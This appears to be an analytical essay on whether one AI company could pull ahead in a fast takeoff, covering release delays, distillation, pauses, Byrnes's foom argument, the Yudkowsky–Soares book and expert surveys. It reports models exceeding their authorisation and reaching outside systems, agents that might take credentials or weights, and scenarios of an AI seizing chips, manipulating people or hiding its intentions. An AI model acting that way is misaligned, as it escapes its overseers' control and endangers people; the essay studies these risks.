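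Companies with similar index scores can also differ in how well their models do AI research, the skill that matters most for a takeoff. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra cut the time needed to train a small language model by an average of 42.9 percent, against 14.6 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol, according to *2027* by therandomarchivist. That makes training 1.75 times as fast with Astra's changes and 1.17 times as fast with Sol's. The two models are nearly level on OpenAI's capabilities index, so a tie between Anthropic and OpenAI on a general index is little help in judging which of them has the better automated researcher.

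The time a model spends inside a company before customers can use it varies, but several cases have dates:

| Model | The company had it by | Customers could use it from | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced it | 16 April 2025 | 4 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026, when partners were already using it | 9 June 2026, when Fable 5, from the same family, came out | At least 2 months |
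| Anthropic's Model 2 | July 2026, when training ended | Not by early November | More than 3 months |
| Anthropic's Model 3 | August or September 2026, when training ended | Not by early November | More than 1 month |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 | Never; OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November | |

Two to four months is a reasonable estimate of the usual delay. It could be longer, because staff don't always start using a model when its training ends, and companies rarely disclose when they do start. It is unclear whether Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, is one of the models METR saw under a codename. AInauten's *Anthropic Model 2 Defeats Mythos 5 in Internal R&D Tests* reports that Model 2 had beaten Mythos 5 on Anthropic's own coding test by August, but the account is secondhand and outsiders can't run the test.

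Rivals also have unreleased models, so delaying releases gives a company a hidden lead only if its delay is longer than theirs. If Anthropic holds its models for four months and OpenAI for two, and their public scores are tied, Anthropic is two months ahead. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't stay reliably within its instructions and authorisation. Customers never got to use it, but OpenAI kept whatever it had learned from building it.

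### Catching up with less compute

Trailing companies have repeatedly matched older frontier models with much less training compute. The table's training compute estimates and ECI scores come from Epoch AI, with the second and third rows using its later edition.

| Follower | Older model with a similar score | Time between releases | Follower's training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version (142.2) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0) | 3 months | An eighth as much |
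| Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 (148.4) | xAI's Grok 4 (147.1) | 6.5 months | About 1/86 as much |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (149.7) | GPT-5 (150.0) | 8.5 months | A seventh as much |

The first row is the most reliable, because Epoch AI labels its estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, three months of progress should cut the compute needed by only about a quarter, but DeepSeek cut it by seven eighths. It may have found better methods independently, learned them from others, trained on other companies' outputs or tuned its model for the benchmarks. Anthropic may also have spent compute on abilities that the index doesn't measure. The scores can't show which of these explanations apply.

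Distillation probably explains part of it. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI says it strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation for GPT-6.2 Astra, and Mowshowitz, writing on thezvi, hopes it is working with Anthropic on the problem. Cooperation would help, since a company that loses access to one leading model can turn to another of similar quality.

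If open-weight developers have relied heavily on distillation, their lag should grow in the months after the leading companies tighten access. If it stays at about four months, they must be getting most of their progress some other way, and a leader would find it harder to hold them back by withholding its best model.

### Staff, theft and written methods

Meta's recovery suggests that a company can quickly buy its way back to the frontier. After its Llama 4 models disappointed in 2025, Meta set up a new laboratory and offered very large pay packages to researchers from rival companies. The team started working together that summer, and in April 2026 it released Muse Spark, which scored 154.6 on the ECI, almost the same as the best model OpenAI had been selling four months earlier. The new staff weren't the only reason for the recovery, because Meta also had plenty of money and chips. A start-up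 that hired the same people might not have caught up.

There is less public evidence about theft. AI 2027 assumes that spies will copy a leading model. According to thezvi, OpenAI's risk analysis also considers that the company's research agents might get hold of credentials or model weights (a model's trained parameters). This isn't far-fetched, since both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported incidents in which test versions of their models got into outside systems. Models that are better at hacking also give more groups the means to attempt a theft. However, a rival that steals weights gets only one model, and would still need the data, code and experience to build its successor.

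Anthropic's redactions to METR's report, which Infobae describes, suggest that the company thinks its rivals haven't discovered the same methods. It could be wrong, since the companies don't know what the others have discovered.

### Whether one company has enough chips

AI companies rarely reveal how many chips they control or how they divide them between research and customers, so training compute is the best public substitute. It doesn't match the rankings well. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, xAI used about 7.6 times as much compute to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, but Grok 4, which came out a month before GPT-5, scored three points lower.

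This suggests that no developer's compute advantage in 2025 was large enough by itself to leave the others behind. Training compute is an imperfect guide to a takeoff, though, because a company could use a modest amount for its final training runs and a great deal for experiments and running AI researchers, the uses that would matter once AI did the research.

Ownership of computing hardware also matters. Google designs its own AI chips and runs its own data centres, while Anthropic rents much of its compute from Google and Amazon, which both develop competing models. A company in Anthropic's position could make its software far more efficient without anyone's permission, but to gain a larger share of the world's chips it would have to persuade its competitors to supply them. They might well agree, since they have been willing to sell to it so far, but they would also notice a sudden rise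 in demand.

### Several companies speeding up at once

Google's leaders now describe the same feedback loop as Anthropic and OpenAI. On 14 October 2026 its co-founder Sergey Brin said that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill" (RSI is recursive self-improvement). Two weeks later its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI was already speeding up training and releases, and that he expected more acceleration over the next year, therandomarchivist reports. Neither gave a measured rate, and executives have an incentive to sound confident on earnings calls.

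Artificial Analysis wrote in November that Google "continues to accelerate its release cadence" with Gemini 4 Neon. But Neon was only slightly better than Gemini 4 Carbon and cost about 17 percent less per task. Frequent small releases can make progress look faster than it is.

OpenAI and Anthropic both use AI agents heavily, but their published figures can't be used to tell which company gets more research out of its AI. In August, OpenAI's research organisation ran AI agents for 3.1 workdays for each human workday, while about 30,000 research and engineering agents were active at the same time on Anthropic's main internal platform, according to therandomarchivist. The figures aren't comparable because OpenAI's measures running time, including time spent on failed work, and Anthropic's counts agents.

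The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI speeds up engineering more at Anthropic than at OpenAI, and substantially more at OpenAI than at Google DeepMind. If these differences lasted, they would widen the gaps between the companies. But the estimate is a judgement rather than a measurement, and Google's Gemini 4 models came close to the other companies' models or passed them on several tests.

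Progress at the public frontier may have sped up across the industry. The top ECI score rose from 150.0 in August 2025 to 161.3 in April 2026, or about 1.3 points a month. Globaia puts the latest top score at 174. If that is the score for mid-November, the rate since April has been nearly 1.9 points a month. Revisions to the index make the comparison rough, and two intervals are too few to establish a trend. Still, Anthropic and OpenAI were level at the end of the faster period, so the speed-up was not limited to one of them.

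### What a pause does to a lead

A company that delays a release loses sales but keeps the model for its own research, and its rivals can't study it, whereas a company that stops training loses progress. OpenAI did both in autumn 2026. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September and briefly paused training of its most capable systems, resuming only after cutting off their internet access, Bloomberg reports.

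Suppose a company three months ahead stops training for two months while everyone else continues. Its lead shrinks to one month, and if research is running at twice its old pace, the company misses four months' worth of progress at the old pace. If its rivals stop for the same two months, it keeps its three-month lead. A leader therefore has good reason to avoid pausing alone and to support a slowdown that binds everyone. A follower can gain by agreeing to a slowdown and then continuing to train.

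In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on all frontier companies to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express. Inside access like the access Anthropic has since given METR could make a pledge to slow down more credible, because competitors otherwise couldn't tell whether a rival had slowed its training or only its releases.

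By late November the slowdown had not shown up in the number of new models. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had all released new flagship models since Amodei's appeal. But if companies usually keep models in-house for two to four months before release, most of these releases reflect work done before the appeal or soon after it. Public scores from early 2027 would be a fairer test of the slowdown.

### What a breakaway would look like

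If the leader's nearest rivals all fell further behind in calendar time over two or three rounds of releases, that would be a much better sign of a local takeoff than the leader's rank on an index. Taking first place would not be a sign of one, and neither would staying there for a long time, since OpenAI held first place for almost a year without leaving Anthropic behind. If research were accelerating everywhere, the gaps in points could widen while the delays stayed the same, as in the earlier example of a lead of a few months. That would be dangerous too, but the followers would still be making the same advances after the same delay.

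Other signs would appear where rankings don't reach:

- The leader stops selling its best model for much longer than its rivals do, even though customers would pay for it.
- Followers need nearly as much compute as the leader did to match its older models, which would mean that methods had stopped spreading.
- Evaluators with inside access find that research is speeding up at one company and not at the others.

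If one company pulled away from the others, public scores would probably be the last evidence to show it, because they would not include that company's newest models. Measurements like those METR made at Anthropic would give a warning if they were repeated every few months at several companies, using the same method.

Public data so far show signs of only one of these patterns, and the signs are weak. The lag for open-weight models has grown from three months to four, but some of that increase could come from changes in the index or from a few well-timed releases by the leading companies. The gap among the top companies has recently narrowed.

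## Fast-takeoff views that do not depend on today's methods

A minority of people in AI safety still expect a takeoff to begin outside the leading companies. They think today's language models will never match people at everything, and that a different kind of AI will abruptly overtake these models, perhaps from a group that nobody is watching. Such a takeoff would not require any company to automate its research first, and comparing the leading companies would give no warning of it.

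### Byrnes's brain in a box

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains learn, gives the most detailed version of this case. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts a "sharp localized takeoff" ("foom" is slang for AI rapidly becoming superintelligent). He admits that this view is unpopular, and guesses that more than 95 percent of people working on AI safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence.

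Byrnes starts from the human brain. People invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which our ancestors needed on the savannah, and the instructions for building a brain fit in a fairly small genome. He thinks most of this ability comes from the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he regards as one learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million similar units. If he is right, a fairly simple recipe for general intelligence exists and nobody has found it. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of the cortex, and none has produced a program that can do what a cortex does.

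The rest of the argument follows in steps:

1. Language models lack this recipe. Companies make up for it with enormous amounts of computing power and engineering, which he expects will never produce an AI that could, for example, found a company and build it into a billion-dollar business without human help.
2. Somebody eventually finds the recipe, probably within 5 to 25 years.
3. The new AI needs very little computing power. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could be enough to train it to human level, though he expects researchers to use something like ten data-centre chips for a couple of weeks.
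4. Once the method does anything that looks like a step towards general AI, superintelligence is only 0 to 30 person-years of research away. That would take at most about two years, and a single training run might cross both thresholds in the same week.

Thirty person-years is the work of 15 people over two years. By Byrnes's reading, the companies in AI 2027 need millions of person-years to make the same progress.

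His figures for computing power are consistent with each other. Ten of Nvidia's H100 chips, each doing about 10^15 calculations a second, do roughly 10^22 in two weeks. That is more than a thousand times less than GPT-4's training took, and at $3 per chip-hour it would cost about $10,000. But the figures depend on his opinion of how much the brain computes. Davidson and Houlden's estimate for a human lifetime of learning, 10^24 calculations, is about a hundred times higher. Even that would probably cost less than a million dollars, which thousands of organisations could afford. Both costs assume that an early version of the method would be about as efficient as a brain, which is doubtful.

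Byrnes's case for a fast takeoff doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement. In Bostrom's terms, he expects one because the right method would make the problem easy, whereas in AI 2027 takeoff is fast because automated researchers put much more effort into a problem that keeps getting harder. He thinks Yudkowsky overemphasizes AI's skill at AI research, since by the time an AI was that good at research, it would already be as good at everything else and the dangerous part of the takeoff would be over.

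### Why he sets aside evidence from language models

Smooth scaling laws, steady benchmark trends and r all describe progress in one family of methods. Byrnes thinks they provide little evidence about a method that gets its abilities in another way.

Language models get their capabilities mainly by imitating human text. In pre-training, a model that sees a word in some context becomes more likely to produce that word there. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that nothing like this happens in people. Someone who hears a baffling sentence asks what it means instead of repeating it. Children who grow up without a grammatical language create one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did with sign language, but a language model trained on text with no grammar would not.

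Imitation quickly gives language models a broad range of human skills, but it is unclear how it could take them much beyond what people know. An AI that learns more like a brain has to learn from scratch, so it would look useless for a long time. Byrnes expects that whatever lets it reach human understanding would also take it further with little additional work. On this account, the long, visible progress from GPT-2 to today's models is a side effect of imitation, and the next method need not repeat it.

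He applies the same reasoning to behaviour. If Claude seems kind, he argues, that is largely because it learned from text in which people are often kind, so its behaviour gives little reason to expect kindness from an AI that never learned by imitation.

Byrnes draws too sharp a division between language models and the kind of AI that he says they don't resemble. He estimates that imitation accounts for about 99 percent of a language model's competence. In his example, the probability of producing a hard mathematical proof might be 10^−50 for an untrained model, 0.1 percent for a pre-trained one and 30 percent for a fully trained one. Pre-training supplies nearly all the factors of ten, but the numbers are invented, and a mathematician would care much more about the rise from 0.1 to 30 percent. Byrnes accepts that the estimate might not hold if companies greatly expand reinforcement learning.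 Reinforcement learning now supplies much of the gain in coding and mathematics, so language models are moving some way towards the other kind of AI.

### Cheap training and a single winner

Byrnes expects that if superintelligence costs $10,000 to train, tens of thousands of groups around the world would be able to build it, so he doubts that governments could control it by watching large data centres. He also expects the crucial research to appear in open papers and public code. Both points seem to favour many competing AIs over a single one.

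Byrnes expects one AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage because the change would be so abrupt. He thinks that in two years or less, the world would go from a nearly useless research program to the equivalent of a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, all thinking at very high speed. Such an AI would find huge opportunities that nobody had yet taken, including poorly defended chips, ways to make money and people it could manipulate. The first AI to seize some chips would be better placed to seize more. Byrnes thinks that five years of weaker AI spread around the world would not prevent this, since a much stronger system could outbid or overpower all of it.

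If training takes two weeks and the method is public, a second group could be two weeks behind the first. To be the only winner, the first AI would have to do something irreversible in those two weeks, such as taking over other groups' computers. The case for one winner therefore depends heavily on what a superintelligence could do almost immediately in a world full of institutions and machines it doesn't control. If the discoverers kept the method secret, they would have longer. Byrnes considers secrecy and a large lead the only realistic way for a careful group to slow down, and he thinks it would gain months at best.

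### Yudkowsky and Soares on speed

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "it" is superintelligence. According to *Book Review*, a LessWrong post, they mean the title literally, and the claim covers any superintelligence built under roughly present conditions with something close to current techniques. Unlike Byrnes's argument, theirs doesn't require a new kind of AI.

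Their argument doesn't need an intelligence explosion either. In the book's online material, they write that capability thresholds "don't matter all that much" to it. The book's fictional AI, Sable, considers improving itself but decides against it for now, as one reader pointed out in the LessWrong discussion of *More Was Possible*. Sable doesn't yet know how to make an improved version that would keep its goals.

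None of the growth models account for hesitation like Sable's. If people can't reliably give a stronger AI the goals they want, an AI may not be able to either, and one that cares about its goals might refuse to build its successor. This would slow a takeoff only if the AI understood the risk and could resist its developers, who might build the successor anyway.

In *More Was Possible*, her review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (IABIED) for Asterisk magazine, Clara Collier complained that the book doesn't fully explain some of its premises. She later withdrew her strongest wording about foom, but in a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to her review, she maintained that the scenario requires "a pretty radical discontinuity between the first AGI and previous systems".

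Who is right depends on which part of the case is being disputed. The claim that current training can't reliably give a superintelligence the intended goals does not depend on a fast takeoff or a single leading company. If five companies used the same flawed methods, they would build five dangerous systems. Having more builders also makes it harder to stop all of them, which is why the word "anyone" appears in the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

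Two other parts of the argument depend more on speed or concentration. The claim that people get no chance to learn from earlier failures requires a large gap between the systems they have tested and the first one that could defeat them. A sudden jump in capability would create that gap, but so could a gradual rise if weaker systems hid their intentions. To defeat humanity alone, one AI would also have to overcome every other AI that people could use against it, which is much easier if one project is far ahead. If several projects are about equally advanced, Yudkowsky and Soares need a further argument that the AIs would side with one another, or at least would fail to protect people. Collier's objection is therefore strong against a story in which one AI acts alone, but weaker against the general warning.

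Gradual progress would not be enough to make AI safe, and critics of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* need not claim that it would. In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MacAskill denies believing that things will be fine as long as capability trends hold, and he favours slowing an intelligence explosion.

### Weaker versions come first

In a reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, Greenblatt applies Christiano's argument to a new method. The first version would be inefficient, perhaps needing a thousand times as much computing power as a human brain to match top experts, but companies would run it anyway in the data centres they built for language models. He expects such a system to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

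He also doubts that a simple idea leads to quick results. A 30-page guide could explain the core of today's language models, yet getting this far took years of work. He expects developers to combine the new method with imitation to make early versions useful sooner, which would make progress smoother. Byrnes thinks the mixture would do harm, just as a student who automatically repeated whatever her teacher said would learn less.

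Byrnes and Greenblatt also disagree about Go. Byrnes cites AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself, as an example of a method that is hard to get to human level and easy to push beyond it. Greenblatt estimates that each tenfold increase in its computing power raised its play by 2 to 4 standard deviations on the scale of human players, so going from skilled to strongly superhuman play took roughly 30 to 300 times as much computing. For AI as capable as the best humans at general work, he expects only 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. If that rate held throughout, covering the same distance would take nearly 40,000 times as much computing.

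The same evidence also shows that a program can improve abruptly within a single training run. AlphaGo Zero, a closely related program, went from about the level of the thousandth-best human player to beyond the best one between hours 15 and 40 of training. But earlier Go programs had already been passing through the human range for years, and DeepMind used a lot of computing power. If language models are like those earlier programs, as Byrnes suggests, on Greenblatt's reading they would automate much of human work before the new method arrived.

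Byrnes challenges defenders of a smooth takeoff to name a bottleneck that would let a method do impressive things but keep it below superintelligence after hundreds of person-years of work. He also argues that once researchers understand the brain's method in outline, they can look up the remaining tricks in about 100,000 neuroscience papers. Greenblatt names efficiency as the bottleneck, since he thinks it would take a while to make an early version as efficient as the brain. He considers it possible but unlikely that the neuroscience papers would quickly supply what was missing. His doubt seems reasonable, because neuroscientists still disagree about what the layers of the cortex do.

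Another objection comes from evolution, which improves brains by small changes that each have to be useful. The human brain therefore probably contains many separate innovations, and a partial copy of it should work somewhat. One commenter gave the good reply that engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder engines that all worked, but someone who copied a modern engine piece by piece might have nothing that ran until the last piece was in place.

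### What past breakthroughs needed

If language models improved through thousands of small discoveries, Byrnes's estimate of 30 person-years looks far too low. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested that premise by training small models with and without well-known improvements. They also compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design for processing text, at several sizes.

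The changes studied account for a 3,360-fold gain in training efficiency by 2023. Replacing the LSTM with an early transformer contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training data contributed another 3.7. Together they make up 88 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale, leaving a factor of about 2.6 for all the other changes. This supports Byrnes, since one idea, the transformer, contributed more than all the others combined.

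But that idea became valuable because companies kept adding computing power. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The 352-fold figure is an extrapolation from models with under 30 million parameters to vastly larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that such progress has helped developers with more computing power more than those with less. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* makes a similar point about DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek trained it on weaker chips, with about an eleventh of the chip-hours that Meta used for Llama 3.1, but its most important innovations work best at large scale.

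This counts against a discovery in a basement, but less than it first seems, because a small team could notice an eightfold advantage in a tiny model. A company with a data centre would still get most of the benefit from the team's idea.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes uses the same findings to argue that developers usually get close to the best possible efficiency soon after they adopt a method. He estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since the transformer total less than tenfold. He checks this against nanochat, which matches GPT-2 for $73, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. His rough breakdown of that 600-fold saving is sixfold from cheaper hardware, fivefold from better algorithms, 2.5-fold from tuning the code to the chips and eightfold from better data. He expects an AI that doesn't depend on human-written data to need no equivalent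 of the data improvements.

Byrnes says he is no expert on training language models and that the comparison isn't strong evidence. Even on his figures, better algorithms and tuning made training 12.5 times cheaper over seven years. A large company could still easily afford to run a new method that began 12.5 times less efficient than its best version, so the delay might be short. If the gap were a thousandfold, as Greenblatt expects, only the large companies could use the method at first. The history of one method can't show which estimate is right, and Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that this kind of progress can support an argument for or against a software intelligence explosion.

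### Many teams are looking

An obvious objection to Byrnes is that somebody would have found a much better method by now. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs in very profitable technologies are rare, but points to wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as ideas that people could have had years earlier. Those comparisons are weak because nobody was spending billions of dollars looking for those ideas. His better example is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. It has carried a million-dollar prize for years, but the difficulty of finding a proof doesn't show that the proof must be long.

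The search is no longer obscure. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes researchers pursuing several alternatives:

- world models, which learn to predict how an environment behaves
- systems that learn entirely by reinforcement
- hybrids of neural networks and explicit rules

This much money makes it less likely that a promising method would stay unnoticed until the last moment. But it revives Yudkowsky's 2008 argument for concentration. If teams pursued very different designs and one worked, the others would have less to reuse.

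In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander expects a new method to change little. He applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb under which something that has lasted nine years will probably last about nine more. Since the transformer appeared in 2017, the rule gives a 50 percent chance of an equally important advance by about 2035 and a 25 percent chance within three years. He argues that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went on scaling up, which companies have already done. They could therefore give a promising new method computing power immediately, and he expects progress to resume at about the same rate from wherever language models had stalled.

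Existing data centres would not necessarily smooth out a jump, and might cause one. If a method needs as little computing as Byrnes thinks, a company that gave it as much as GPT-4 received would be using about a thousand times what it needs to reach human level. This would also move the takeoff from the basement to whichever of a few rich companies adopted the method first.

### Which premises could be checked

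| Premise | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Language models can't reach full human ability | Automated research stalls wherever it needs new ideas | Systems built on language models run long projects or whole businesses without people |
| The new method needs little computing power | A small model matches much larger ones without copying their outputs | New methods work well only on large clusters |
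| Little research separates impressive results from superintelligence | Other new methods pass through the human range in one or two attempts | Progress takes years even after the main idea is public |
| One group gets there first and stays ahead | The successful method is secret or hard to copy | Other groups reproduce it within weeks |

Only the premise about language models is likely to get a clear test soon, and Byrnes expects one. The evidence so far is mixed. He predicted that language models would remain everyday tools, like search engines and code editors, but METR found that AI probably caused most of a doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress, which goes well beyond that. However, the agents' poor judgement in the shadow evaluations is roughly the weakness he describes.

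The other premises are harder to test in advance, because Byrnes predicts that the new method will look unimpressive until shortly before superintelligence. Years without a promising rival to language models would therefore be consistent both with his view and with there being no such method. He also counts a method as impressive only when it does things that language models can't, so the bar rises as language models improve. That alone could shorten the interval between "impressive" and "superintelligent", even if the method itself was improving gradually.

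### If automated researchers find the new method

Automated research could bring a new method sooner. In the forum post *Beliefs and position mid 2026* (2026), a writer who doubts that transformers can lead to transformative AI gives a timeline of 2 to 10 years, with more weight on the early years because they expect language models to speed up the search. If the search would take people ten years and AI made it five times as fast, it would take two years.

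This kind of search might also avoid the shortage of experiment compute. Byrnes thinks researchers working with small toy models will find the new method, and a company could run thousands of those experiments at once. But no automatic score would show which odd result was the start of something important, and the agents in the shadow evaluations were bad at choosing which results to pursue.

Byrnes doubts that language models will discover the new method, and says it would hardly matter to him if they did, because his concern is what happens afterward. But who discovers it matters a great deal for concentration. A lone researcher who published the method would give everyone a chance to use it, while a company whose agents found it would already have the chips and a habit of secrecy, and could keep it for itself. Byrnes's argument and the argument from automated research together therefore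 make a local fast takeoff more likely than either does alone.

Either argument could be right without the other. Automated research on language models could accelerate for years without leading to a new kind of AI. If r is below 1 for language models, the speedup from automated research would die out, but a small group could still find a method to which past estimates of r don't apply.

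## What researchers and forecasters expect, and how their views moved

Byrnes could only guess how many people in AI safety and governance disagree with him. Several groups have asked researchers and forecasters what they expect, and some have asked the same people again later. Most of their questions are about how fast AI will advance, and very few are about whether one company will get far ahead.

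### What AI researchers said in surveys

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that the group questioned people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major AI conferences, and reused almost all of its 2016 questions.

*2022 AI expert survey results* reports that the median respondent saw an "about even chance" that an argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. The median respondent also gave a 60 percent chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within 30 years of reaching roughly human level. A takeoff that takes decades isn't fast, so these researchers were much less confident of a takeoff within months than "about even chance" suggests. They answered in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT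 was released.

The 2023 round was much larger, with 2,778 researchers (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Critics argued in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey may have leaned towards an alarmist view. A poll of this size helps show what the field thinks on average, but most of the respondents have never worked on a frontier model.

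### Twenty-five interviews

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 people, held in August and September 2025 and lasting 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics and five came from other companies and non-profits.

Twenty of the 25 named automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. But 16 raised technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Eleven mentioned a shortage of computing power and five a shortage of data. Fifteen distinguished having or choosing good ideas from carrying out experiments, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. A year later, the agents in the shadow evaluations failed in much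 the same way.

Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement. Academics more often expected obstacles that would require new concepts. One former company researcher said that people inside had seen earlier objections turn out wrong. A PhD student said that academics who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". People at the companies said that believers tend to leave academia and join them, while sceptics pointed out that companies have investors to impress. Where people work could therefore partly explain the opinions of either group.

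The study has several weaknesses:

- Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and Field's team found some of them by searching for papers on terms such as "recursive self-improvement". People who thought the subject silly probably stayed away.
- Field devised the categories alone, and no second person checked them. For some counts, the team had Claude sort the transcripts.
- The abstract says that 17 of the 25 expected companies to increasingly reserve their most advanced research systems for internal use. In the body of the paper, only 20 gave a clear answer on whether companies would release such systems, and half of those expected them to stay internal.

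The interviews are best read as a collection of arguments. Their percentages say little about AI researchers in general.

### What forecasting panels expect

In August 2025, METR (2025) published a pilot survey it had run with the Forecasting Research Institute. The participants were eight people with experience in forecasting AI and ten "superforecasters", who have unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments or on forecasting platforms. They estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would require the pace of progress to triple.

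The median expert gave a tripling a 20 percent chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8 percent. On the assumption that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median rose to 18 percent, while the experts' barely moved, to 20.5. METR concluded that AI success at such projects would resolve most of the disagreement. It would do so only by changing the superforecasters' minds, and both groups would still think a tripling unlikely.

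Anthropic's recent pace would not meet this standard. If METR's 1.9 is a rough measure of growth in effective compute, the company made 1.9 years' worth of ordinary progress in a year. It would need another 4.1 years' worth in the next year to reach six.

The participants disagreed far more about what would follow. They considered four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling within a year or a disaster on the scale of COVID. The experts' median probability was above 18 percent for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 percent. The gap remained even when they assumed that AI progress had sped up tenfold. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, the superforecasters doubted that faster AI research would quickly overcome physical and technical barriers elsewhere. All these medians are fragile because there were only 18 participants, and their answers sometimes differed by several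 orders of magnitude.

In June 2025 the institute also launched a larger panel of AI scientists, economists, policy specialists, superforecasters and members of the public. Participants spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In the eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. If they do, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

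The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A company could automate its own research well before it had such a system. But if automated research led to superintelligence within a year or two, a system would soon meet the definition, so a median of 2050 still implies that most of the panel doubts an early fast takeoff.

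Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the average rating of AI's expected impact by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, on a ten-level scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. These are modest shifts over nine months in which AI coding tools improved greatly.

The panel's short-term forecasts have been too low. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14 percent of the problems in a difficult coding benchmark in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The advance was smaller than it sounds because the benchmark had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and one reader pointed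 out that earlier models had solved three between them.

The median expert surveyed in spring 2026 expected that, by the end of the year, AI would complete software tasks of 3.4 hours with 80 percent reliability. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos. The institute had found similar underestimates on three older benchmarks. Missing a benchmark by four years doesn't mean that a forecast for AGI is wrong by the same amount, but it is a good reason to treat 2050 as a late estimate.

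Question wording can also push answers the other way. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, objected to a question that made panelists choose among slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. A panelist who expected less progress than the slow scenario could not record that view.

### A statement from 22 authors

The September 2026 position paper by Chan and colleagues gives no odds. Its 22 authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They write that AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. They add that some tentative extrapolations have AI completing months-long research projects by mid-2028. They think an intelligence explosion might soon follow and want governments to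 prepare before it starts.

They are frank about how little evidence they have on the things that could prevent one:

| Possible obstacle | What Chan and colleagues conclude |
|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | Probably wouldn't prevent an explosion, though the data are limited and the models simplified |
| Compute for experiments | The evidence is mixed |
| Training data | Depends on the field. AI research gives fast feedback, while biology may not |
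| Tasks that are hard to automate | Needn't prevent an explosion if automation is fast enough, but nobody knows which tasks will remain |
| Long training runs and other slow steps | No direct evidence on how much they matter |

Agreement among 22 prominent people from rival companies and universities matters politically because it makes the idea harder to dismiss as a fringe concern. It adds less as evidence, because the paper relies partly on growth models that three of its co-authors, Davidson, Eth and the economist Anton Korinek, helped write.

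Chan and colleagues treat concentration of power as a risk and make no forecast about it. They argue that checks on power work only while nobody can "vastly out-think and out-execute the others". People with secret access to a frontier system might use it to persuade key decision-makers. A government that automated its main functions would need fewer people's cooperation to seize or hold power. A state that feared a rival's lead might threaten to strike first, or do so.

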